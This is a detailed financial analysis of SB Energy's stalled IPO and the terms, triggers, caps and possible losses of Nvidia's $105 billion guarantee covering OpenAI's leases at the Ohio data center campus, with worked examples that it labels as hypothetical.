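On May 22, 2026, SB Energy confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026). Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) had reported the plan the day before. SB Energy filed publicly on September 1 without setting a price or number of shares, but bankers reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. They valued the company at about $60 billion, so the IPO would sell roughly a tenth of it.

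Ten of the 19 banks arranging the offering are also listed as lenders in SB Energy's permitting notice. If the offering succeeds, those banks would earn fees, and there would be more equity to absorb losses before the lenders lost money.

SB Energy has not reserved the proceeds of its offering for Ohio, though some reports describe them that way. According to Quartr, the company plans to use the money for general corporate purposes, including construction at any of its data center, power and storage projects, and its managers have broad discretion over how to spend it. The Milam County campus, which is already under construction, may well need some of the money first.

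In August the technology news site The Information reported that SB Energy might list its shares as early as September. Companies usually start a roadshow, a series of meetings with possible investors, about two weeks after filing publicly, as 金融界 notes. SB Energy instead amended its filing on September 21, and two days later it was still waiting for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, to finish its review, according to 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*. SB Energy cannot sell shares until its filing takes effect.

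By October SB Energy had a problem with investors as well as paperwork. On October 22, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might list in December or wait until 2027. Investors had objected to the $60 billion valuation because SB Energy had no data centers in operation, according to 金融界's account of the article. That valuation is about 216 times the company's annual revenue. The ratio exaggerates the problem a little, since the revenue comes from solar power, which is not why investors would buy the shares. But it shows that almost all of the valuation depends on rent that the company has not started collecting.

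Rising interest rates hurt a company like SB Energy more than most because it expects more than 80% of its contracted backlog to arrive after the eighth year. A dollar of rent due in 2040 is worth about 50 cents in 2026 to investors who want a 5% annual return, and 26 cents if they want 10%. Even a modest change in the return that investors demand therefore makes a large difference to the value of SB Energy's shares. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had recently reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, before falling back to about 5%.

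AI shares were also falling. The main index of American chip stocks dropped 6.7% on October 22 and closed more than 26% below its June high. Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, had withdrawn its IPO earlier that month. SB Energy's executives expected Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to go public in November, and were waiting to see how investors received the offering. If it went well, SB Energy might follow in December.

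SB Energy has not given up on the offering. It filed another amended prospectus on November 19, but was still private a few days later. AI shares fell again in November and early December, so a listing in 2027 looks more likely than one before the end of the year. SB Energy could also accept a lower valuation, but it would then have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

A delay holds up both the $5 billion to $7 billion from the offering and Nvidia's $3 billion investment, which is in two parts and tied to the offering. Together, the offering and Nvidia's investment would bring in $8 billion to $10 billion. If lenders required owners to put up 20%, as in the example above, that would support $40 billion to $50 billion of construction, or about 2 to 2.5 IT-GW. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio would need only about $3 billion of equity, assuming that figure refers to computing load.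 The full campus would need about $31 billion, so SB Energy would have to raise equity several more times even if this offering succeeded.

Until then, SoftBank is the obvious source of money. It could probably pay for the first buildings without an IPO, but it may find the rest harder to fund. SoftBank raised about $11.1 billion in its September bond sale, mainly to pay for its investment in OpenAI, according to 金融界, and by late October its shares had lost about half their value since June. SoftBank is already heavily exposed to OpenAI, and funding the campus would increase that exposure.

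## What Nvidia's guarantee covers and when it pays

Nvidia's guarantee gives SB Energy's lenders some protection if OpenAI fails, but Nvidia does not simply take over the rent. It owes the main payment only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy wants the lease to end, and the finished building brings in less from a new tenant or buyer than an amount fixed in advance. Nvidia redacted the payment formula and most of the numbers in the public template, titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", but left most of the steps readable.

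### Buildings or rent

A landlord who doubts that a tenant will pay usually asks for a rent guarantee. The guarantor pays whenever the tenant doesn't, until the lease ends or the landlord finds another tenant. OpenAI's parent company has given SB Energy this kind of guarantee. Nvidia seems to have done something similar for a few smaller companies that rent out AI computing. It says those guarantees, which total at most $3.5 billion, cover the companies' "data center lease obligations in the event of their default".

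A residual value guarantee normally pays out if a leased asset is worth less than a promised amount when the lease ends, not if the lessee misses payments. Suppose a guarantor promises a leasing company that a car will be worth $15,000 at the end of a three-year lease. If the car then sells for $12,000, the guarantor owes $3,000, even if the driver made every payment on time.

Nvidia's contract combines features of a rent guarantee and a residual value guarantee. As with a rent guarantee, Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults. Each guarantee expires on the 20th anniversary of the lease's start, so if OpenAI pays for all 20 years, Nvidia pays nothing even if the buildings are worthless by then. But if OpenAI defaults in year six, for example, Nvidia's payment depends mainly on what SB Energy can get for the building, as with a residual value guarantee.

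Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, compared the arrangement to a car lease and wrote that it covers what the buildings are worth, "not what OpenAI owes". Nvidia's press release encourages that reading with a headline stating that Nvidia "Guarantees SB Energy's PORTS-Pike Technology Campus". The reading is right about how the main payment is calculated but misleading about the risk. Nvidia is insuring SB Energy against OpenAI's failure rather than a fall in the price of data centers, and the value of the building determines how expensive that failure is.

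Nvidia's descriptions also mention rent. Its quarterly report limits the guarantees to "defined portions of lease and power payments". *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a question-and-answer post Nvidia published on the day of the deal, lists those payments "along with a specified residual-value commitment". Axios called the whole amount "conditional lease and power payment obligations". The contract supports the two-part description, because Nvidia can owe a lump sum based on the building's value and also some of the tenant's running bills after a default.

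The size of the guarantee is another reason to doubt the headline. Nvidia expects SB Energy to build the initial 4.25 IT-GW in nine construction phases, or about 472 megawatts each. That is also the average size of the campus's 17 buildings, so each phase is almost certainly one building with its own lease and guarantee. Dividing $105 billion by nine gives about $11.7 billion per building. That would be an odd amount to guarantee, because it is about a quarter more than the $9.3 billion or so that an average building should cost to construct.

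At least part of the difference arises because the contract's guaranteed minimum value, the scheduled amount for each lease, includes "data center, power, and transmission related costs". The average of $11.7 billion is also about what 20 years of OpenAI's rent on one building, at the estimated $1.15 billion a year, would be worth on the first day to an investor who wanted a 7.5% annual return. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Nvidia's maximum liability is about as large as it would be if Nvidia had guaranteed the rent. Under the actual guarantee, however, SB Energy first has to count whatever it can recover from the building.

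### When a guarantee takes effect

Nvidia signed the guarantees in August 2026, but each one generally takes effect only when its lease starts. Nvidia expects SB Energy to complete the first phase in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029, and the last in 2030. In early December 2026, Nvidia had therefore signed guarantees for all nine buildings, but probably none had taken effect. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

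The building also has to be ready for service before Nvidia pays. If OpenAI defaults before it is ready, SB Energy can claim the covered loss amount (the sum Nvidia owes after a default) only after finishing the building to the standard in the lease, as though Nvidia were the tenant. Nvidia makes the first decision on whether the building meets that standard. Nvidia redacted the contract's procedure for cases where SB Energy disagrees.

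This could be a serious gap for lenders, because they pay out most of their money during construction. If OpenAI became insolvent in 2027, SB Energy would have several unfinished buildings, no tenant and guarantees that had not yet taken effect. It would have to find the money to finish the buildings before Nvidia owed a covered loss amount.

Two redacted passages may cover the period before the lease starts. One is an exception to the rule that the guarantee starts with the lease, and the other is the formula for the "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", which Nvidia may have to pay. Banks would be reluctant to finance construction without protection against OpenAI's failure, so it would make sense for Nvidia to have promised some for this period.

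### From a missed payment to a trigger event

If OpenAI misses a payment, SB Energy has to give Nvidia the chance to pay on OpenAI's behalf before ending the lease. If SB Energy notifies Nvidia later than it notifies OpenAI, Nvidia gets an extra day for each day of delay. Nvidia does not have to pay at this stage.

Nvidia would probably pay OpenAI's rent if OpenAI were only temporarily short of cash. A month's rent on an average building is roughly $96 million, far less than Nvidia might owe if the lease ended. Paying it would also keep a major customer for Nvidia's chips in the building.

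If neither company pays in time, the tenant is in "Monetary Default" under the contract. The tenant's insolvency can also lead to a default under the lease, even if it has not missed a payment. But neither kind of default is enough on its own to make Nvidia pay. For a trigger event, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to end it, so it cannot claim the covered loss amount and keep OpenAI as its tenant.

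SB Energy doesn't have to send OpenAI a termination notice to show that it intends to end the lease. It must not end the lease yet, because one of Nvidia's options is to take it over.

Many things that could hurt SB Energy are not trigger events. Nvidia owes nothing if data center prices collapse while OpenAI keeps paying, if OpenAI leaves half its servers switched off, or if OpenAI breaks a lease term unrelated to money or insolvency. If OpenAI pays late and SB Energy chooses to give it more time, no trigger event occurs until SB Energy stops waiting.

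A monetary default is a failure to pay the "Project Agreement Costs" on Nvidia's redacted list, so it isn't clear that every missed payment counts. According to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), Nvidia's August 17 filing refers more simply to OpenAI failing to make payments under a lease. The list therefore probably includes the basic rent but may leave out smaller charges.

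After a trigger event, SB Energy sends Nvidia a formal notice, and a verification period begins. During this period, Nvidia checks that the default is real and meets the contract's conditions, and SB Energy has to provide the information Nvidia reasonably asks for. Nvidia also has to pay certain costs during the period. Nvidia redacted the costs and the length of the period.

### Nvidia's five choices

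Before the verification period ends, Nvidia can choose what happens to the building. It redacted the detailed terms of the first four options, but their outlines are public.

| Nvidia's choice | What happens | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | No covered loss amount, but the new tenant presumably pays the rent |
| Relet | SB Energy has to make commercially reasonable efforts to find a new tenant | Any shortfall |
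| Sell | SB Energy puts the building up for sale | Any shortfall |
| Let the lease end | SB Energy gets the building back without a tenant | Probably a covered loss amount, on redacted terms |
| Defer | Nvidia waits up to a year, then picks one of the other four | Certain costs while it waits |

Under the template Nvidia published, it can go straight to a sale, or take the lease itself without anyone first trying to find another tenant. The template doesn't support the fixed order in Dina's article, published nine days earlier, in which SB Energy has to try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it, and can turn to Nvidia only for any remaining shortfall. The redacted terms may set a minimum rent for a new tenant, but the public text doesn't require that rent to match OpenAI's.

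Taking over the lease would make sense for Nvidia if OpenAI's rent were by then below the market rate, or if Nvidia knew a cloud company that wanted the space. Nvidia already does something similar elsewhere. Its quarterly report lists about $20 billion of commitments under data center leases that have not yet started and that it expects to pass on to other companies.

Deferring could save Nvidia money because the contract bases the guaranteed minimum value on the scheduled amount at the date Nvidia pays, not the date OpenAI defaults. If the scheduled amount for a building falls by $500 million a year, waiting a year reduces Nvidia's maximum payment by about $500 million. But Nvidia has to cover costs in the meantime, so waiting pays off only if those costs are lower than the reduction or if the market is likely to improve.

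Nvidia will presumably choose whichever option is cheapest for itself, which may not suit SB Energy or its lenders. They might want a quick sale when Nvidia would rather wait for a tenant. SB Energy seems to have some say over reletting, since the contract refers to the option being chosen by "Guarantor or Landlord", but the public text doesn't specify the circumstances. Lenders who take over a building are also bound by Nvidia's choice, because any agreement with a lender that has a claim on the building has to preserve Nvidia's rights.

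The process could easily take more than a year from the first missed payment. OpenAI and Nvidia each have time to fix the default, and Nvidia also has time to verify it and may then defer. SB Energy may still need months to find a buyer or tenant for a building that uses as much power as a city.

### How much Nvidia pays

Nvidia redacted the whole formula for the covered loss amount, but its August 17 filing, as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), gives a rough version. Nvidia pays an amount "generally equal to any shortfall" between the guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling the building. If SB Energy recovers more than the guaranteed minimum value, the covered loss amount is zero.

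Some definitions in the template give clues to the rest of the formula. SB Energy can subtract the costs of a sale, up to a limit, from the price before the shortfall is calculated. The template also defines a discount rate, which presumably converts a new tenant's future rent into a single sum in today's money. Another definition covers SB Energy's annual return on its own investment in the building. That return may be used to limit how much SB Energy can profit from a default, perhaps by giving Nvidia part of the proceeds above a certain level. The uses of these last two terms are guesses, because the terms appear only in their definitions and, presumably, in the redacted passages.

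The building still has costs while SB Energy looks for a tenant or buyer. SB Energy first has to pay these Project Agreement Costs from OpenAI's security deposit and the debt service reserve, which is cash set aside to pay lenders if the rent stops. If those run out during a certain period, whose length Nvidia redacted, SB Energy has to use its own money. After that period, it can ask Nvidia to pay. If Nvidia chooses to defer, Nvidia has to pay certain costs from the start of the deferral. SB Energy also has to make reasonable efforts to keep the costs down.

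As long as Nvidia keeps making certain payments, SB Energy must also pursue OpenAI's parent company under the parent's guarantee and claim on the tenant's insurance for lost rent. Any money SB Energy collects from these sources lowers Nvidia's maximum liability by the same amount. If SB Energy collects it after Nvidia has paid the covered loss amount, it must give the money to Nvidia.

Once Nvidia has paid everything due on a building, it has no further liability for that building. It can then try to recover the money, but only from the tenant and its parent, not from SB Energy or the building. OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify" Nvidia for everything it pays, according to the August 17 filing. If Nvidia receives any reimbursement before it has paid SB Energy in full, it must pass that money on to SB Energy.

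State of AI points out that this promise is circular, because Nvidia pays when OpenAI can't, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia the money it didn't have. The guarantee is therefore not riskless, but the argument slightly overstates the problem. Creditors of an insolvent company often get some of their money back. OpenAI could also stop paying for one building because of a dispute, or because it no longer wanted the space, while it still had plenty of cash. Nvidia's claim could then be worth its full amount.

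### A default in year six

The following example uses invented numbers for one building. OpenAI has paid $1.15 billion a year and defaults at the end of year six, with 14 years left on the lease. The guaranteed minimum value is then $9 billion. Nobody fixes the default, SB Energy intends to end the lease, and Nvidia confirms the trigger event.

In the first version, Nvidia chooses a sale. A buyer pays $6.1 billion, and SB Energy receives $6 billion after $100 million in sale costs. Nvidia owes the difference of $3 billion. If creditors later recover 30 cents on the dollar in OpenAI's bankruptcy, Nvidia gets back $900 million, for a net loss of $2.1 billion.

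In the second version, Nvidia chooses reletting, and SB Energy finds a tenant that will pay $1.1 billion a year for the remaining 14 years. At a discount rate of 8%, that rent has a present value of about $9.1 billion. Nvidia owes no covered loss amount because this is more than the guaranteed minimum value.

| | Sale | Successful reletting |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
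| Recovered by SB Energy | $6.0 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Covered loss amount | $3.0 billion | $0 |
| Recovered from OpenAI by Nvidia | $0.9 billion | $0 |
| Nvidia's final loss | $2.1 billion | $0 |

The example leaves out bills that Nvidia might have to pay in the meantime, which could be substantial even in the second version if the building stood empty for a year. Under an ordinary rent guarantee, Nvidia would instead owe $1.15 billion a year until SB Energy found a new tenant, or $16.1 billion in total if it never did.

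The amount Nvidia would owe depends heavily on the discount rate, which is redacted. At 10% instead of 8%, the same new tenant's rent would be worth only $8.1 billion, and Nvidia would owe $900 million even though the tenant was paying almost as much as OpenAI had. The new rent matters even more, since Nvidia would owe about $2.4 billion at the 8% rate if the tenant paid only $800 million a year. State of AI argues that a low rent is more likely, because demand would probably be weak if OpenAI had failed.

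In this sale, the guarantee would protect SB Energy, SoftBank's developer, as well as its lenders. If SB Energy had borrowed $7.4 billion for the building at 7%, as in the earlier financing example, it would still owe about $6.1 billion after six years. The sale alone would repay almost all of that, so most of Nvidia's $3 billion would go to SB Energy, which would otherwise lose everything it had invested in the building. The real split depends on the schedule, and some of the money may have to go to the power and transmission commitments that the guaranteed minimum value includes. But if the amounts on the schedule are anywhere near the average of $11.7 billion at the start, the guarantee protects SB Energy too.

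### The cap

Nvidia's guarantee has a total cap of $105 billion, well below the roughly $250 billion it had been considering, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The total cap would rise if Nvidia guaranteed more of the campus. Each building also has its own cap, which Nvidia calls the "Liability Cap" and lists in a schedule that it left out of the filing.

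When the deal became public, State of AI noted that Nvidia had not explained whether the cap applied before or after subtracting the proceeds of a sale or a new lease. The template mostly settles this. The cap limits Nvidia's payment, which covers only the shortfall, so the proceeds are subtracted first. In the example above, the $3 billion payment is far below any likely cap. A payment would approach the cap only if a building were nearly worthless or the unpaid bills were very large.

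Nvidia could owe more than the scheduled maximum for a building, because each building's limit has at least two exceptions. One is in a numbered paragraph of the redacted formula for the covered loss amount. The other lets SB Energy claim a redacted item on top of the limit. A separate clause on Project Agreement Costs helps explain the second exception, because only some of Nvidia's payments toward those costs count toward the limit.

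Nvidia probably could not owe more than $105 billion altogether. The contract caps total liability for all the guarantees at that figure, and the August 17 filing applies it to Nvidia's "aggregate payment obligation". Both descriptions are broad enough to include the running costs. But the contract also contains the exceptions, and SB Energy might argue that they apply to the total cap too.

According to the quarterly report, Nvidia's maximum liability rises with each completed phase, and the amount for each phase then shrinks over its 20-year lease. In its question-and-answer post, Nvidia wrote that its remaining exposure declines as OpenAI pays "and capacity comes online". The second part is misleading, because new capacity adds to the exposure.

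The table below shows how this could work, again with invented assumptions. Three buildings open at the start of each year from 2028 to 2030. The most Nvidia could have to pay for each building starts at $11.7 billion and falls by a fixed amount every year until it reaches zero.

| Start of year | Buildings open | Nvidia's maximum liability |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 | $35 billion |
| 2029 | 6 | $68 billion |
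| 2030 | 9 | $100 billion |
| 2035 | 9 | $74 billion |
| 2040 | 9 | $47 billion |
| 2045 | 9 | $21 billion |
| 2050 | 9 | $0 |

On these assumptions, the total never reaches $105 billion because the first buildings' amounts start to fall before the last buildings open. The real amounts may fall more slowly at first. If they follow the balance of a loan with equal yearly payments at 8% interest, about 68% of the original amount would remain after ten years, compared with 50% in the table. Lenders would prefer that schedule because it would match what SB Energy still owed them.

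### What ends a guarantee early

The template lists nine events that end a guarantee automatically, three of which Nvidia redacted. The public ones include the end of the 20 years, full payment of the covered loss amount, and OpenAI exercising a right to end the lease. OpenAI can also replace Nvidia's guarantee with a bank guarantee, letter of credit, or surety bond if the issuer's credit rating is high enough.

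The event most likely to matter is OpenAI reaching the required credit rating, which Nvidia describes only as "satisfactory". State of AI argues that this makes the guarantee more a substitute for a credit rating than a hedge on real estate. That seems right, because if Nvidia were insuring the value of the buildings, it would have no reason to end the guarantee when OpenAI became a more reliable tenant.

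Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* that Nvidia doesn't control the rating that would end the guarantees. Nvidia would be glad to see them end, but the lenders have more to worry about, because OpenAI's rating could later fall. Under the public text, the guarantee ends when OpenAI reaches the required rating, and nothing restores it after a downgrade. OpenAI could reach the rating in 2031 and lose it in 2035, leaving lenders with more than a decade of loan payments still due and no guarantor. Nvidia may have redacted a protection against this, such as a requirement that OpenAI hold the rating for several years before the guarantee ends. If the full text has no such protection, lenders could ask OpenAI or SB Energy for a replacement guarantee in their own loan agreements.

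The rating rule also applies to a new tenant that replaces OpenAI, or to a company that guarantees the new tenant's lease. That clause would have little purpose if reletting always ended Nvidia's liability. In the second version of the example, Nvidia might therefore still be guaranteeing the new tenant's lease, and could face another claim if that tenant also failed.

Selling a building does not by itself end the guarantee. SB Energy can transfer the guarantee to the buyer along with the lease. It can also sell the building and keep the right to any payments from Nvidia, if the buyer gives up its own claim to them. Nvidia cannot transfer its obligations to another company unless SB Energy agrees, and SB Energy may refuse for any reason.

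### What Nvidia redacted

Nvidia published the contract without the schedule of guaranteed minimum values and redacted the credit rating that would end the guarantees. Universal Asset Owners had expected the contract to reveal both, and called them "the whole risk". Nvidia also redacted what it and SB Energy must each do under four of the five choices, and how long Nvidia has to pay before SB Energy can sue.

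American securities rules let a company redact terms that are "not material" and that it treats as confidential, and Nvidia gave that standard explanation at the top of the contract. The explanation is hard to accept for the payment formula, because a discount rate of 10% instead of 8% would increase what Nvidia owes by $900 million in the reletting example, which covers only one of the nine buildings.

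Lenders and rating agencies have a better chance than Nvidia's shareholders of seeing the contract's terms. The contract allows for sharing them in confidence, although Nvidia can refuse. A prospective buyer of one of the buildings may learn that a guarantee exists, but needs Nvidia's consent to see its terms.

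## How much Nvidia could lose

Nvidia would owe the full $105 billion only if OpenAI defaulted on all nine guaranteed buildings when the guarantees were near their peak and the buildings proved almost worthless. If new tenants paid a little under half of OpenAI's rent, Nvidia would owe roughly $44 billion on the assumptions below. It could afford that from its 2026 profits, but it would probably have to pay when its profits were shrinking.

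### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In late July 2026, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia was also reportedly considering a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips, but the terms it announced in August did not include that financing. On August 14, the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion and would at first cover only half of the site. Nvidia made these changes to address investors' concerns about its exposure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. On August 17, the companies signed the deal with a guarantee of $105 billion.

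Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. The July proposal would have covered 8 IT-GW, with a limit of about $31 billion per IT-GW. At that rate, the limit for the initial 4.25 IT-GW would have been about $133 billion. The smaller coverage therefore accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction, and a lower limit per IT-GW accounts for the other $28 billion.

Nvidia may still take on much of that exposure again. If it exercised its option on the remaining 3.75 IT-GW at the rate it agreed to in August, about $25 billion per IT-GW, its maximum exposure would rise to about $198 billion.

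The type of guarantee may also have changed. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) described the July proposal as a way to underwrite OpenAI's lease and construction commitments. The signed contract instead ties the main payment to the building's value, a change that Dina considered more important than the lower limit. This makes a very large payment less likely than under a plain rent guarantee. But the July terms never became public, so it's hard to tell how much of this protection was new.

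### Maximum, expected and recorded losses

The guarantee caps Nvidia's possible loss at $105 billion. Its expected loss is the average of the amounts it might have to pay, weighted by their probability. The liability in its accounts is a separate amount that depends on accounting rules and can be far below the cap.

The table below estimates the range of Nvidia's possible losses by extending the earlier example of a default in year six to all nine buildings. It keeps the $9 billion guaranteed minimum value, the 14 remaining years and the 8% discount rate, and assumes for simplicity that every lease is at the same stage.

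| New tenant's yearly rent per building | Value of that rent per building | Nvidia owes for nine buildings |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | $9.1 billion | $0 |
| $800 million | $6.6 billion | $22 billion |
| $500 million | $4.1 billion | $44 billion |
| No tenant or buyer | $0 | $81 billion |

If OpenAI had a 20% chance of defaulting and a default would leave Nvidia owing $22 billion, Nvidia's expected loss would be $4.4 billion. The 20% is hypothetical, and nobody outside OpenAI has a good basis for estimating the chance of default precisely.

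Under American accounting rules, a company can record a guarantee in two main ways. Under Topic 460, the standard for guarantees, it generally records a liability when it issues the guarantee, even if it doesn't expect to pay. It records the liability at fair value, which is roughly what an independent company would charge to make the same promise. It must also disclose the maximum it could owe and record the credit losses it expects.

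If the guarantee counts as a derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else), the company instead revalues it every quarter and reports the change as a gain or loss. A guarantee that only reimburses a creditor for a debtor's missed payments is usually exempt from this treatment. The Ohio guarantees are harder to classify because the main payment also depends on a building's value.

Nvidia treats its earlier guarantees for companies that rent out AI computing as credit derivatives. In its report for the quarter that ended on July 26, Nvidia (2026) described the fair value of those guarantees as "not significant". The companies had placed $712 million in escrow, which would cover part of any loss.

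Nvidia's July balance sheet includes no liability for the Ohio guarantees because Nvidia signed them in August. The company disclosed the $105 billion maximum in a note to the accounts, but didn't classify the guarantees or estimate their fair value there. Most of them take effect only when the leases start, so it is unclear how much Nvidia has to record before 2028.

If Nvidia classifies the guarantees as derivatives, shareholders could notice trouble earlier, because a decline in OpenAI's finances could reduce Nvidia's reported profit years before OpenAI missed a payment. The guarantees' fair value should be higher than the expected loss, because an independent guarantor would charge extra to cover losses that are most likely in a bad market.

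### Could Nvidia afford it?

The cap is almost twice the cash and marketable debt securities the company held in July, and 30 times Nvidia's earlier guarantees.

| Nvidia's finances | Amount | $105 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable debt securities, July 26 | $56.6 billion | 1.9 |
| Shareholders' equity, July 26 | $229 billion | 0.46 |
| Net income, quarter to July 26 | $59.7 billion | 1.8 |
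| Net income, quarter to October 25 | $65.3 billion | 1.6 |
| Earlier guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | 30 |

Nvidia earned more than the cap in those two quarters. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and operating income of $77.5 billion. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. If it suspended both for five months at the same rate, it would save enough to pay the $44 billion in the example.

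Nvidia would also have time to find the money, because it would settle each building separately, after a process that could last more than a year. It can borrow easily, at least in good times. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds, including 30-year bonds at an interest rate of 5.625%.

Nvidia's equity protects it less against a loss than its size suggests. About $99 billion of its assets in July were shares, warrants and other stakes in other companies. Many of these are AI companies, which would probably lose value in the same circumstances that could make OpenAI default. Rising prices for such stakes also added $7.8 billion to Nvidia's pre-tax income in the July quarter.

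Nvidia has other large commitments. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total seems to leave out the Ohio guarantees, because Nvidia's other commitments were already $422 billion in July, and the $111 billion increase in supply commitments brings them to $533 billion, close to Shilov's total.

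These comparisons all use Nvidia's 2026 finances, but the guarantees start in 2028 and would probably peak around 2030. Nvidia could be much richer by then. In June, S&P Global Ratings forecast that it would generate $276 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. But that forecast assumes strong demand for AI, so it is little help in judging what Nvidia could afford after a slump.

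### Why the losses could come together

The main worry about the guarantee is that OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when the buildings would be hard to relet or sell and Nvidia's own sales would be falling. Investors call this "wrong-way risk" because the amount at stake grows just as the other party becomes less able to pay.

OpenAI could also default while AI use kept growing, if rivals took its customers or its costs outran its revenue. Those rivals would then need more computing and might want finished buildings with power, so Nvidia could lose little or nothing on the guarantee. Still, OpenAI has committed to so much computing that a general slump in AI use is one of the more likely reasons it would fail.

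If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would also lose future sales to OpenAI, even if every other customer kept buying. Nvidia said in a question-and-answer post on August 17 that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030, including the guaranteed part of the Ohio campus.

Nvidia's expected loss can be much larger if OpenAI is more likely to default during a property slump. Suppose again that OpenAI has a 20% chance of defaulting, and that Nvidia would owe $44 billion if the default came during a slump and nothing if it came in a strong market. If slumps occur a quarter of the time and are unrelated to whether OpenAI defaults, there is a 5% chance of both, and the expected loss is $2.2 billion. If three-quarters of OpenAI's possible defaults happen in slumps, the chance of both rises to 15% and the expected loss triples to $6.6 billion. Valuing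 the guarantee on average property market conditions would therefore make it look much too safe.

Nvidia's sales depend heavily on the same market. Data centers brought in about 93% of its revenue in the October quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). If revenue fell by half from that quarter's level, with the same gross margin and operating expenses, Nvidia would still have operating income of about $34 billion a quarter and could earn $44 billion in about four months. If revenue fell by 80%, it would need about 16 months. Its margins would probably shrink too, so it would need longer in either case.

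Several of its other commitments would become more expensive in a slump as well:

- Nvidia has agreed to buy up to $36 billion of computing from AI clouds. It owes less if other customers use the capacity, so it would owe more if they stayed away.
- It could be left with the $20 billion of data center leases that it plans to pass on to other companies.
- It would have to pay for parts and factory capacity it no longer needed, unless suppliers let it cancel or postpone.

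Nvidia's supply commitments are probably a bigger risk than the Ohio guarantee. At October's cost of sales, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production. If sales fell by half, it would cover almost seven years. Nvidia can adjust some of these contracts, but even 12% of the $390 billion would exceed the $44 billion in the example.

Nvidia's supply commitments and its guarantees may not peak at the same time, though. In July, Nvidia expected to pay $267 billion of its $279 billion in supply commitments by January 2029, when only the first Ohio buildings should be open. A slump in 2027 would therefore hurt Nvidia mostly through its supply contracts. If the slump came in 2031 instead, all nine guarantees would be in force. This timing helps only if Nvidia doesn't replace the old supply contracts with equally large new ones.

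### Who else could use the buildings?

Nvidia has responded to this worry by saying that another customer could take over the site. Its post described Nvidia computing as "versatile, fungible and broadly adopted" and said the company could resell the capacity to cloud companies, businesses, AI labs or startups. State of AI called this a "genuinely strong argument" but also wrote that the assumption that Nvidia could recover value this way is "the whole structure".

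The argument is stronger for chips than for buildings. Many customers use Nvidia's software and could run their programs on its hardware, and an owner could rent out a few servers at a time or move them. But Nvidia's guarantee covers buildings in Pike County, and their owner would have to find tenants willing to use them there.

Few companies could lease all nine buildings, because the rent would be about $10 billion a year at OpenAI's estimated rate. The obvious candidates are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which accounted for about 89% of the capital spending of seven large AI infrastructure companies, according to KBRA's *AI Credit*. Oracle and Anthropic might also want several gigawatts, so there are about six plausible tenants. Amazon and Alphabet design their own AI chips, but the lease terms would largely keep those chips out of the buildings.

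SB Energy could split the campus among several tenants, with each taking one or two buildings. These could include smaller cloud companies, but many of them have weak credit too. Nvidia wrote in its post that the largest cloud companies and businesses with good credit secure their own sites, and that it steps in for AI labs that can't. The tenants most likely to need the Ohio buildings could therefore be the least able to promise 14 years of rent.

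The guaranteed buildings would face a lot of competition for new tenants. If OpenAI failed after meeting all its commitments to Nvidia computing, about 7.75 gigawatts at other sites could need new users, as could any finished buildings in the unguaranteed part of the Ohio campus. OpenAI gets computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Hong notes. These companies might otherwise be good replacement tenants, but they would have their own empty capacity to fill.

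Large supplies of electricity are scarce, and a finished building with a grid connection could save a tenant years of waiting. Amazon, Google and Meta already operate data centers around Columbus, north of the site. Lilly also mentioned Anthropic and Google when describing how Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was overseeing the allocation of the site's power in July. If OpenAI had failed then, its rivals might well have competed for the space.

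Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* is more optimistic about the property. The analyst firm argues that lenders can assess land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years "with actuarial confidence", and that Nvidia has taken on the harder risk, the tenant. Futurum is right that the tenant is the harder risk, but it overstates how confidently lenders can assess the property. Actuaries rely on many similar past cases, and nobody has ever had to relet more than 4 gigawatts of data centers after an AI company failed.

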